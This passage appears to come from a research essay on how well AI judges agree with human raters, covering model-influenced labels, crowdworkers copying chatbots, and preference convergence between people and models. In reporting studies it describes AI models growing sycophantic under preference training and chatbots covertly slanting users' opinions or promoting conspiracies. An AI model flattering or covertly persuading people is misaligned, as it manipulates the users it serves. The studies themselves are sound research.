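The judge in that study, GPT-6 Luna, had a kappa of 0.91 with the experts. Han and Kim tested the same model on Chatbot Arena votes and found a kappa of 0.05. The two studies differed in set-up as well as items, since *MKA* let the judge run code and view images of the files. A model's agreement with people can evidently range from almost none to almost complete, depending on what it judges and how.

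A judge can also look closer to human performance when the task is easy. GPT-6 Luna was 3.6 points below human–human agreement, compared with 5.1 points for GDPval's grader. But Luna disagreed with experts on 3.8% of checks, about 19 times as often as experts disagreed with one another (0.2%). GDPval's grader disagreed with people only about 1.2 times as often as people disagreed with one another.

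### Making rates comparable

The simplest way to make rates comparable is to give every judge the same items. If the items have to change, researchers can correct for the mix by calculating agreement separately for close and unequal pairs, then averaging the results with fixed weights. Epidemiologists do the same with age groups when they compare death rates between countries with younger and older populations. In the earlier example, the older judge scored 90% and the newer one 79%. If close and unequal pairs each get half the weight, the older judge scores 82.5% and the newer one 86%, which correctly ranks the newer judge higher.

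This requires studies to publish the agreement rate and the number of items in each group. They should also define the groups without using the verdicts being compared, for instance by using separate votes to measure the gap between two models. Otherwise they risk the same selection effect that makes AI judges look better than people on disputed items. A study that filters its items would need to report how many it dropped and label a sample of the dropped items, as Ryu and colleagues did.

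Reweighting can't correct for differences in scoring rules or in how ties are treated. Researchers need the individual verdicts, including ties and reversals, to recalculate every rate in the same way. They also need to use the same number of raters per label, because pooling more votes makes a label easier to match.

Even then, two equally close pairs may not be equally hard to judge. Two weak models from 2023 might be evenly matched because each makes obvious mistakes on different questions, so raters could easily pick the better answer each time. Raters might find it harder to choose between two strong models from 2026 that are evenly matched because both give excellent answers to nearly every question. No choice of weights can make MT-Bench results comparable to those from GDPval or HealthBench, because MT-Bench has no hour-long comparisons of professional files and no physicians checking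 answers against medical criteria.

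## Human labels influenced by a model

A label recorded as human can come partly or wholly from a model. This can happen when researchers show raters a model's suggestion, when people check labels that a model has already produced, or when raters secretly ask a chatbot. Agreement with an AI judge can then rise even if people's underlying preferences have not changed. As a result, two studies that use the same questions and answers can report different agreement rates if a model influenced the human labels in only one of them.

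### Suggestions shown to raters

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic and marked which of 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

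A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpt and could accept or ignore them. One saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", another in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and the third saw them already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
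| Share of GPT-4's themes that all five people also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the crowd's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The last row compares the control group with people who saw the plain list. GPT-4's output was the same throughout, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. Its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on health education and support, but stayed at 0.81 on discussion of the post-pandemic future. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about vaccination. The control group found people basing their decision on data in four excerpts, while the group that saw the plain list found this in 19.

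Ordinary quality checks would have missed this. Raters who saw suggestions took no less time than the control group, failed simple comprehension questions about as often, and felt more confident. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found them.

When Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, that model's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided crowd's. Labels influenced by one model would therefore probably also favour a judge from another developer, though to a lesser extent.

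Some of the change may have been an improvement. With 20 themes to consider, people can easily overlook one, and agreement among the unaided crowdworkers was only low or medium. The community workers who wrote the list of themes had also labelled the conversations, so one way to check would be to compare both crowds' labels with theirs. According to the paper, crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts.

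*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with one another. Giving all raters the same suggestion will raise their agreement whether or not the suggestion is right. Higher human–human agreement, which researchers usually treat as a sign of reliable labels, therefore does not by itself show that the labels are reliable when raters have seen a model's output.

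### Persuasion or correction

The MT-Bench study included a small test of how people respond to an AI judge's reasoning. Raters who had voted differently from GPT-4 saw its explanation and could call it wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change their vote. Zheng and colleagues report that raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. In 41%, they accepted the reasoning but kept their vote, which suggests that many items had more than one defensible verdict.

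A model's influence on human labels could have a large effect on the agreement rate. GPT-4 and human raters agreed on 66% of first-turn items with ties counted. If raters switched to GPT-4's verdict on 34% of the items where they disagreed, agreement would rise to about 78%. With ties dropped, the same rate of switching would raise agreement from 85% to about 90%.

Zheng and colleagues take the result to mean that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. An example from the voting page supports this. A user had asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully, and GPT-4's judgment was that one assistant's headlines did not address them. A rater who changed their vote after reading that judgment was probably correcting an oversight.

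The test could only move votes toward GPT-4's choice. Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw a fluent explanation for its choice and none for their own. Raters who already agreed never saw an argument for the other answer, so nobody knows how many of them would also have switched. Reading GPT-4's reasoning may also have influenced how raters voted on later questions, which would have raised the main agreement rate. Comparing each rater's early and late votes could test this.

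When a task has known answers, researchers can tell whether a model corrected raters or merely persuaded them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether statements were factually correct. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than raters without help. Showing raters two contrasting outputs in a debate seemed to reduce the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined cases in which a wrong suggestion led people away from the correct answer, which unaided raters had found. Some of these questions were tedious, and people seemed to rely on the suggestion instead of doing the careful work required.

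The influence is much weaker in other tasks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed an AI's annotations of emissions tables and could check each entry against the source. They had only a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, and the AI's accuracy on the first three tables didn't affect how they handled the next seven. Their attitudes towards AI did affect their corrections.

Letting people review a model's labels can also produce better labels than either would alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built preference data for training, measured how often different methods reproduced an existing set of human labels:

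| | Objective preferences | Subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without a model | 81% | 76% |
| Model with human curation | 87% | 77% |

The reviewers did better than people working alone when preferences were objective, and about the same when they were subjective. This is evidence that the reviewers corrected some of the model's choices, since approving them all would have left the last row close to the first. The evidence holds only if the people who made the original labels had not relied on similar models.

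The two explanations are compatible. A model's good reasoning can help a rater notice a real mistake, but equally fluent reasoning can lead a rater to abandon a correct answer, and the agreement rate rises in both cases.

Reviewing only disagreements creates a further bias. Suppose a rater and an AI judge choose between two answers and disagree on 20 of 100 items. If the rater reconsiders only those 20, every changed vote raises agreement, even if the original vote was right. Any mistakes they share are among the other 80 items and are never reviewed. The review would be fairer if the rater also reconsidered a random sample of those 80.

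*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their writers, kept raters' first judgments independent by showing them the model's output only afterwards. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model had caught some real omissions, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which raters had failed to mark as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. The revised labels may well be more accurate, but using them to measure the same model's agreement with humans would inflate the result, because the model's output influenced them. The first judgments are still suitable for measuring agreement.

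### Raters who secretly use a model

The best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the result might not apply to tasks where models are less useful.

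Recent estimates of model use among survey participants differ widely between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, which many academic researchers use. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted text for every open question, or who admitted using a model. These rules flagged 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific.

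The Prolific figure is based on four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Neither figure is a confirmed count, because Xu and Malkin could not verify who had used a model. When asked, all 150 Prolific participants across three versions of the survey denied using one. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of participants in the main survey had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

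*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides the largest direct record. It linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. Assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a small group of workers, and researchers routinely approved these submissions. ChatGPT histories would not show use of other chatbots, and people who share their histories may have less to hide.

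Even if copying is rare across a platform, it can be common in one dataset. Preference datasets often collect hundreds of labels from each rater, so in a panel of ten, three people who copy can affect 30% of the labels.

The problem also affects companies that build the models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do the work. These cases don't show how common the practice is.

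Researchers' reports are no better as a measure of prevalence. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 reported noticing model use in their data. Of those 44, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast work. Writing style can't reveal model use when the label is a click on A or B, and speed may be a poor clue. The people whom Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

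Almost all these estimates concern written answers, and people who use a model to write may still choose their multiple-choice answers themselves. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly in the researchers' tests, and the researchers suspect that some participants had a model write their text but clicked through the remaining questions carelessly. Careless clicks lower agreement with an AI judge, whereas copied verdicts usually raise it, so an estimate of model use on a survey isn't enough to tell whether agreement measured from a set of preference labels is too high or too low.

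### The effect of copied labels

Suppose an AI judge agrees with honest human labels on 80% of two-way comparisons. Raters then copy 30% of the labels from a model that matches the judge 95% of the time. If c is the share of copied labels, h is the agreement with honest labels and m is the agreement with copied labels:

measured agreement = (1 − c)h + cm = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 84.5%

The judge gains 4.5 percentage points without changing a single verdict. Human–human agreement barely moves. Suppose two honest raters agree 81% of the time, an honest rater agrees with a copied label 80% of the time, and two copied labels agree 95% of the time. With 30% copying, 49% of pairs contain two honest labels, 42% contain one of each, and 9% contain two copies:

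human–human agreement = 0.49 × 0.81 + 0.42 × 0.80 + 0.09 × 0.95 ≈ 82%

| Share of labels copied | Judge and human labels | Two human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| 30% | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| 60% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Every copied label raises the judge's score, but human–human agreement rises noticeably only when both labels in a pair are copies. When 30% of labels are copied, it rises by less than one point. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the human–human rate without ties has a standard error of nearly two points, so a change that small would go unnoticed. The judge's 84.5% wouldn't look suspicious either, because a human–human rate of 81% is compatible with an upper limit on the judge's score as high as 89%.

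The resulting figures are similar to the 85% and 81% from MT-Bench. Those two numbers alone are therefore not enough to rule out that its raters copied, though the similarity is not evidence that they did.

Two models can realistically agree on 95% of clear comparisons. On the Chatbot Arena sample, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with Claude 95% of the time and with GPT-3.5 94% of the time. Those figures also exclude verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, so a worker who asked a chatbot only once would probably agree with the judge somewhat less often.

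The calculation also assumes that people copy at random. They may be more likely to copy when a comparison is difficult, where honest agreement is lower. If the judge would have agreed with honest labels on only 65% of the copied items, and on 80% overall, copying would raise the measured rate to 89%. Random clicking lowers the measured rate. If 15% of labels were copied and another 15% were coin tosses, the measured rate would be about 78%, slightly below the honest rate of 80%.

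Copying can also make newer judges appear better than older ones. Suppose an older and a newer judge both agree with honest labels 80% of the time, but raters copy some labels from a current chatbot that matches the newer judge on 95% of items and the older one on 85%. If raters copy 30% of their labels, the newer judge scores 84.5% and the older one 81.5%. Testing both judges on the same labels would not remove this three-point difference, because it comes from the labels.

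### Detection without an answer key

Comparing each rater with the others may fail to expose one who copies a model's answers. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one human rater at a time with a language model and recalculated alpha, a measure of the group's agreement. On film ratings, the change was small enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence. On political fact-checks, the test could not establish equivalence, so a model may be easier to spot on some tasks.

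*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works on clicked labels as well as text. The researcher asks a model to label the same questions as the human raters, then looks for agreement among the raters that the model's labels cannot explain.

Take 100 comparisons on which the researcher's model chose answer A. Suppose two honest raters both choose A on 70 of them, both choose B on ten, and split on 20. A third rater copies the model and always chooses A. The method measures how often each person agrees with an honest colleague on the same comparison, then subtracts how often their verdicts match on two different comparisons from this group:

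| | Honest rater | Rater who copies |
|---|---|---|
| Same comparison | 80% | 80% |
| Different comparisons | 68% | 80% |
| Score | 0.12 | 0 |

Simple agreement rates don't distinguish a rater who judges honestly from one who copies the model's label. A test that separates them takes comparisons with the same model label and measures how much more often a rater matches a colleague on the same comparison than on different ones. Honest raters score higher because they tend to reject the model's choice on the same items. A copier's verdicts contain nothing beyond the model's label, so they match a colleague's equally often in both cases. The full method repeats this for each label the model can give and averages the results.

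Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each with labels from two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured how often a genuine rater scored higher than a cheat, where guessing would give 0.5. Their method averaged 0.85, while four alternatives, including simple agreement, averaged 0.65 to 0.70. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, their method was only slightly better than the best alternative.

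A score of 0.85 is useful for checking a whole dataset but too low to justify accusing an individual. Some genuine raters scored below the average cheat. The test also treated all the original raters as honest, although some may have been careless or used a model.

The method works best when the researcher correctly guesses which model people copied. Labels from a different model often left much of the correlation between the copied labels and human labels unexplained. Even two separate runs of the same model remained somewhat correlated. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their main practical claim to simple cheating, in which a rater answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. The claim does not cover raters who form their own view and then combine it with the model's, as people often do when they see a suggestion.

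An honest rater who shares the model's preferences would also get a low score, because their labels would look the same as copied ones. Removing low scorers could therefore exclude the people who agree with the judge most and push the agreement rate below its true value. Keystroke records, or having raters relabel some items under supervision, could help distinguish honest raters from copiers.

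## Whether people's preferences are moving toward the models'

People may be starting to judge answers more as AI models do, which would raise agreement rates even if the AI judges stayed the same. Published writing now contains more of the words that AI models use often, and in experiments AI has shifted people's opinions and even their perceptions. Evidence about how people judge the quality of answers is much more limited, but it suggests that they have become harder to please and still choose between two answers much as before.

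Convergence toward the model means that people's own judgments change, not that they copy a chatbot's verdict. It can affect only labels collected later, so it does not affect tests that reuse the 2023 MT-Bench votes.

### A model in which both sides move

Suppose a single number describes how strongly a verdict rewards detail. People start at h₀ = 0, which means they prefer short answers, and the AI judge starts at j₀ = 1, which means it prefers long ones. In each period, such as the time between two generations of models, the judge closes a share a of the gap between them and people close a share b:

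next h = h + b(j − h)

next j = j − a(j − h)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the gap shrinks to 1 − a − b times its previous size each period. If the agreement rate depends only on the gap, we can infer a + b from it, but not a or b separately.

The point where the two sides meet does depend on who moved more. The quantity a·h + b·j stays constant, because people's move adds ab times the gap and the judge's move subtracts the same amount. Once the gap has closed, both sides are at the same point:

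end point = (a·h₀ + b·j₀) / (a + b)

The table compares a case where most of the movement comes from the judge (a = 0.3, b = 0.1) with one where most of it comes from people (a = 0.1, b = 0.3). Both cases assume that agreement starts at 60% and would be 90% if there were no gap.

| Period | Agreement in both cases | Judge moves more: people / judge | People move more: people / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
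| 0 | 60% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.90 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.84 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.80 |
| Long run | 90% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.75 |

The agreement rates are identical in every period, even though the judge has largely adopted people's taste for short answers in the first case and people have largely adopted the judge's taste for long ones in the second. Taking a rising agreement rate as proof that judges are improving assumes that b is zero.

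The model includes only the two sides' influence on each other. People also learn from sources other than AI models, and developers may train a judge to reward something that few raters notice, such as a correct proof. If both sides came to value correctness, agreement could rise without either influencing the other. Even so, b is the number that matters here, measured on verdicts about quality.

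### The training loop

The two kinds of movement can reinforce each other. Raters choose between answers, and developers train new models to produce more answers like the chosen ones. People then read those models' answers every day, and some of these readers supply the next set of labels. If reading has changed their taste, the next models learn the changed taste.

The best evidence for the first step, from labels to models, comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot answers in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them talked to the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which.

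The trained models' first answers were 71 characters longer on average. On scales from 1 to 10, they also scored about half a point higher for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend. People again gave higher ratings to answers with these traits. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about two points higher out of 100, after accounting for length. An AI model scored the traits, so the exact sizes of these effects depend on how it scored them, but their direction is consistent with the loop.

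Kirk and colleagues also found that users and models influenced each other within single conversations. When the model was more sycophantic in one turn, the user tended to be slightly more so in the next, and the user's effect on the model was more than twice as large. In the terms of the model above, both a and b were positive and a was larger. But how people behave over a few minutes may have little to do with what they will prefer next year.

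*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how such a loop could make a whole population confidently wrong. In the model, each person keeps collecting independent evidence about an unknown quantity. The AI learns from everyone's beliefs and reports a combined belief back to each person. People treat that report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own view, so they count their view twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the error grows with each round.

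Whether this happens depends on trust. Let N be the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People end up permanently wrong if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

and reach the truth otherwise. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough.

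Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends on how the AI's trust grows with the number of users. If the AI gave 100 people together only as much weight as one fully trusted person, λ₁ would be 0.01, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves for the loop to lock in an error. They acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. They also list checks missing from their model, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human beliefs.

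They then simulated the loop with 100 language model agents, which held opinions on topics such as population decline and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see all their views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions were varied at first but later clustered near one extreme. Language models played both the people and the authority, so the simulation illustrates how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence about how people behave.

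### Changes in language and topics

The broadest sign of models' influence is in word choice. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) split sentences from 2020 and 2021 news articles in half and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the second half. Juzek then compared the model's endings with the originals to find which words it overused. In English, the model used forms of "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 continuations, while the journalists had used them in 16.

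Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages and fell in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. It rose 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian but fell 33.2% in Persian. Words that people and the model used at the same rate became 4.5% less frequent on average. Some of the variation may come from changes in which news sites the collection covered. This can't be checked because it doesn't record the source of each sentence.

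These counts measure published language and don't show that anyone's taste has changed. A journalist may write "emphasize" more often after seeing it everywhere, or a chatbot may have written the text. Some of the words were also slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and Juzek makes no strong causal claim.

The models also don't share a single set of preferences for people to move toward. Juzek compared rankings of the English words that each model family overuses. The GPT model's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Haiku, but only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. People who picked up ChatGPT's habits would not necessarily agree more with a Gemini judge.

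People can like a model's style even if models haven't changed their preferences. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared about 37,800 language-technology papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the later papers, plain words such as "use" were less common relative to words such as "utilize". They also asked 20 experts to rate passages from older papers alongside versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Overall, the experts found the polished versions easier to understand and more exciting, yet many of their comments about language models were negative.

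Either side of the two-sided model could explain that preference. The experts may have learned to like polished prose by reading it for two years, or GPT-3.5 may have written that way because its training had rewarded what people already liked. A study done at a single time can't distinguish these explanations.

Juzek suggests that repeated exposure makes models' wording familiar, and so easier to process and more acceptable. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. However, *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of music listening, summarises two large reviews in which liking rose over the first exposures, peaked and then fell as people grew bored. Some widely mocked AI words may already have declined in scientific writing, although others are still spreading.

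If readers grow tired of a model's style, b becomes negative, but agreement can still rise. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, people move away from the judge, but the judge moves toward them faster. The gap shrinks by 20% each period, and both end at −0.5, which is farther from the judge's starting point than people were at the start. Agreement would rise throughout, even though people had come to dislike the style the judge initially preferred.

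Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models on a free website. They measured how varied the topics in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, as the hypothesis predicts.

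The per-user results were weaker. Among the most active 1% of users, topic variety was lower after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why variety fell. People may have used the newer versions for different tasks. Less variety in topics does not mean that people moved toward the model's opinions, and the study did not ask users to judge answers.

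### Changes in opinion and perception

Experiments can show that a model caused a change. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side.

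People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that argued against social media had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose own view differed from the assistant's, more than half thought its suggestions were balanced.

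Converted roughly into agreement rates, these results mean that a judge that always answered "good" would have agreed with 35% of the people who wrote alone and 45% of those who wrote with the favourable assistant, a gain of ten points with no change in the judge. But the survey came minutes after the task, so the gain may have faded quickly. The question also concerned an opinion about society, and whether an assistant can change which of two answers people think is better is a separate question.

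In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested a complete human–AI feedback loop in the laboratory. People briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people classified 53% as sad. An image-recognition model trained on their answers amplified the bias, classifying 65% as sad.

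A new group of participants then judged 300 sets of faces, seeing the model's verdict on each set after giving their own. Before this stage, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the last block, they called 61.4% sad, about three quarters of the way to the model's rate. They gave these answers before seeing the model's verdict on the same faces, so they weren't copying it. The bias did not grow when the verdicts came from other people.

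This is the clearest evidence that people can absorb a model's bias into their own judgment. The setting favoured this effect, though, because participants saw the model's verdict on every item immediately after giving their own, and the images were hard to judge in half a second. Raters who check a model's labels all day are in a similar position, but someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with emails almost never sees it compare two answers.

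A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found much less influence in everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, these participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support for a specific proposal. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

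The large effect of open persuasion is consistent with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI changed more minds in conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. In the field experiment, the chatbot rarely made the covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered a mention.

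Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the subject later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. In another test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

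The field experiment is evidence that people do not generally adopt whatever a chatbot favours. It is weaker evidence about taste, because a chatbot reveals an opinion on basic income only occasionally but shows its style in every reply. Someone who reads ten well-organised answers a day may come to expect that kind of answer without anyone trying to persuade them. Political opinions and expectations about writing could easily change at different speeds.

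### Changes in judgments of quality

Votes on Chatbot Arena are the data most similar to the human labels used to calculate agreement rates. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that, over more than a year, voters increasingly rejected both answers as bad. Individual voters became stricter over time, and later newcomers started out stricter than earlier ones. Measured changes in the questions, the website and the way it ran the models did not explain the trend.

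When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start. People had raised their standard for a good enough answer, but their judgment of which answer was better had not visibly changed. Better models probably helped to raise the standard, since the overall share of "both are bad" votes ended close to where it had started even though the models on the site had improved greatly.

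Stricter standards among voters can change the agreement rate even if their preferences aren't moving toward the models'. Suppose an AI judge never calls a tie and matches the voter's choice in 80% of the cases where the voter names a winner. If a study counts "both are bad" as a tie, and more of these votes raise the share of ties from 20% to 30%, agreement with ties counted falls from 64% to 56%. With ties dropped, the headline rate stays at 80% despite the substantial change in people's judgments.

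Stable choices between answers suggest that b was small in 2024, at least for this kind of verdict. But the measure only shows whether people still prefer stronger models. It would miss a change in taste that affects the choice between two equally strong models, such as a growing preference for headings and bullet points. It also doesn't cover 2025 and 2026, when many people became daily users.

*PRISM-X* covers part of that later period and follows the same individuals. In November 2023, participants had each written two to five sentences about how they wanted AI models to behave. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants their old statements, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

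If heavier use changed people's preferences quickly, more of them should have disowned their earlier statements. Kirk and colleagues also grouped the specific wishes in those statements by theme. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

The 92% probably overstates how stable preferences were. Participants saw their old statement before answering, and agreeing with it is easier than working out what they want now. Asking them to write a new statement first would have been a stricter test. Given the option, 46.8% edited the old text, and the average edit changed 121 characters. That is about one sentence in a statement of two to five sentences, though the researchers call these edits small.

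The statements are also general. A person can want honest and concise answers in both years but change their mind about how long a concise answer is, and agreement rates depend on these more specific judgments. About four in five of these people had already used a language model by 2023, so their preferences may already have been affected by then.

The participants' choices are a better test than their statements. In 2025, each participant entered a question and picked the best of four answers, all from Llama models. They picked the model trained on their own 2023 ratings in 31.8% of trials, the model trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5%, the model without this training in 22.0%, and a model that only received a description of the person in 17.7%. Picking at random would give each model 25%.

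Ratings from 2023 therefore still helped to predict what people would choose in 2025. Part of the advantage came from length, since people tended to pick longer answers, but the model trained on each person's own ratings kept an advantage after the researchers controlled for length. The old ratings would have been useless if tastes had changed completely, but not if they had changed partially, so this result rules out a large b but not a modest one.

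Neither study had people judge the same pairs of answers twice, years apart, and compared both sets of verdicts with an AI judge's. The evidence so far favours slow change in taste or none, and the stronger effects on language and opinion do not show that taste is changing too.

### Learning and loss

Even if people's preferences are moving toward the models', the change may be an improvement. Someone who has used good AI answers for two years knows more about what an answer can offer than someone seeing one for the first time. On this view, the raters of 2023 were beginners, and later raters have learned to notice flaws such as a missing source or an evasive paragraph. The pickier voters on Chatbot Arena fit this description.

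First impressions are a poor standard for judging AI answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated answers when they received them and again after acting on the advice, and they often revised their first ratings, particularly for accuracy and relevance. A conventional study uses only the first ratings, so it would have counted an AI judge as wrong wherever the judge agreed with the later ratings instead.

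The opposing view is that people can come to prefer something because it is common or flattering, and that such a preference is a less reliable guide to quality. *PRISM-X* gives this some support, because the traits people rewarded included sycophancy. A rater used to constant praise may mark down an answer that points out a mistake, which would teach the next model to praise more.

When a question has a correct answer, it can show whether people became more or less accurate by moving toward a model's judgments. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, exactly half of the sets of faces were more sad than happy, so people who moved toward the biased model made more mistakes. They also found that people's judgments improved when the AI was accurate. People learned from the model in both cases, so a judge's agreement with them would rise whether their judgments got better or worse.

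People's own sense of having learned something is less reliable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. The model could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people rated the model more informative when it argued for the conspiracy.

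A later correction reversed that effect. This suggests that a practical way to test a changed preference is to tell people what the model left out and see whether they still hold it. A rater who still prefers the longer answer after learning that half of it is padding has a more considered preference than one who changes their mind.

A change in people's preferences can also leave them worse off by their own standards. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which 3,534 people used AI models that encouraged a personal relationship to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of the conversations diverged from their desire to continue them, a pattern that can accompany dependence. Their psychological and social health did not measurably benefit. If such users chose the friendlier of two answers, their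 label would reflect what they wanted, which may not be what was good for them.

The disagreement is hardest to settle in matters of taste, where later evidence can't show who was right. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), two groups compared passages by human writers with passages by AI models given instructions and examples. The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human prose for quality by odds of about eight to one. The 516 general readers, all college-educated, leaned toward the AI prose.

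Arguably, the general readers are the audience, and prose they enjoy is good prose for them. But trained readers may notice faults that others miss. The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08), but this doesn't show which view is right, because people who attended similar courses may share the same conventions.

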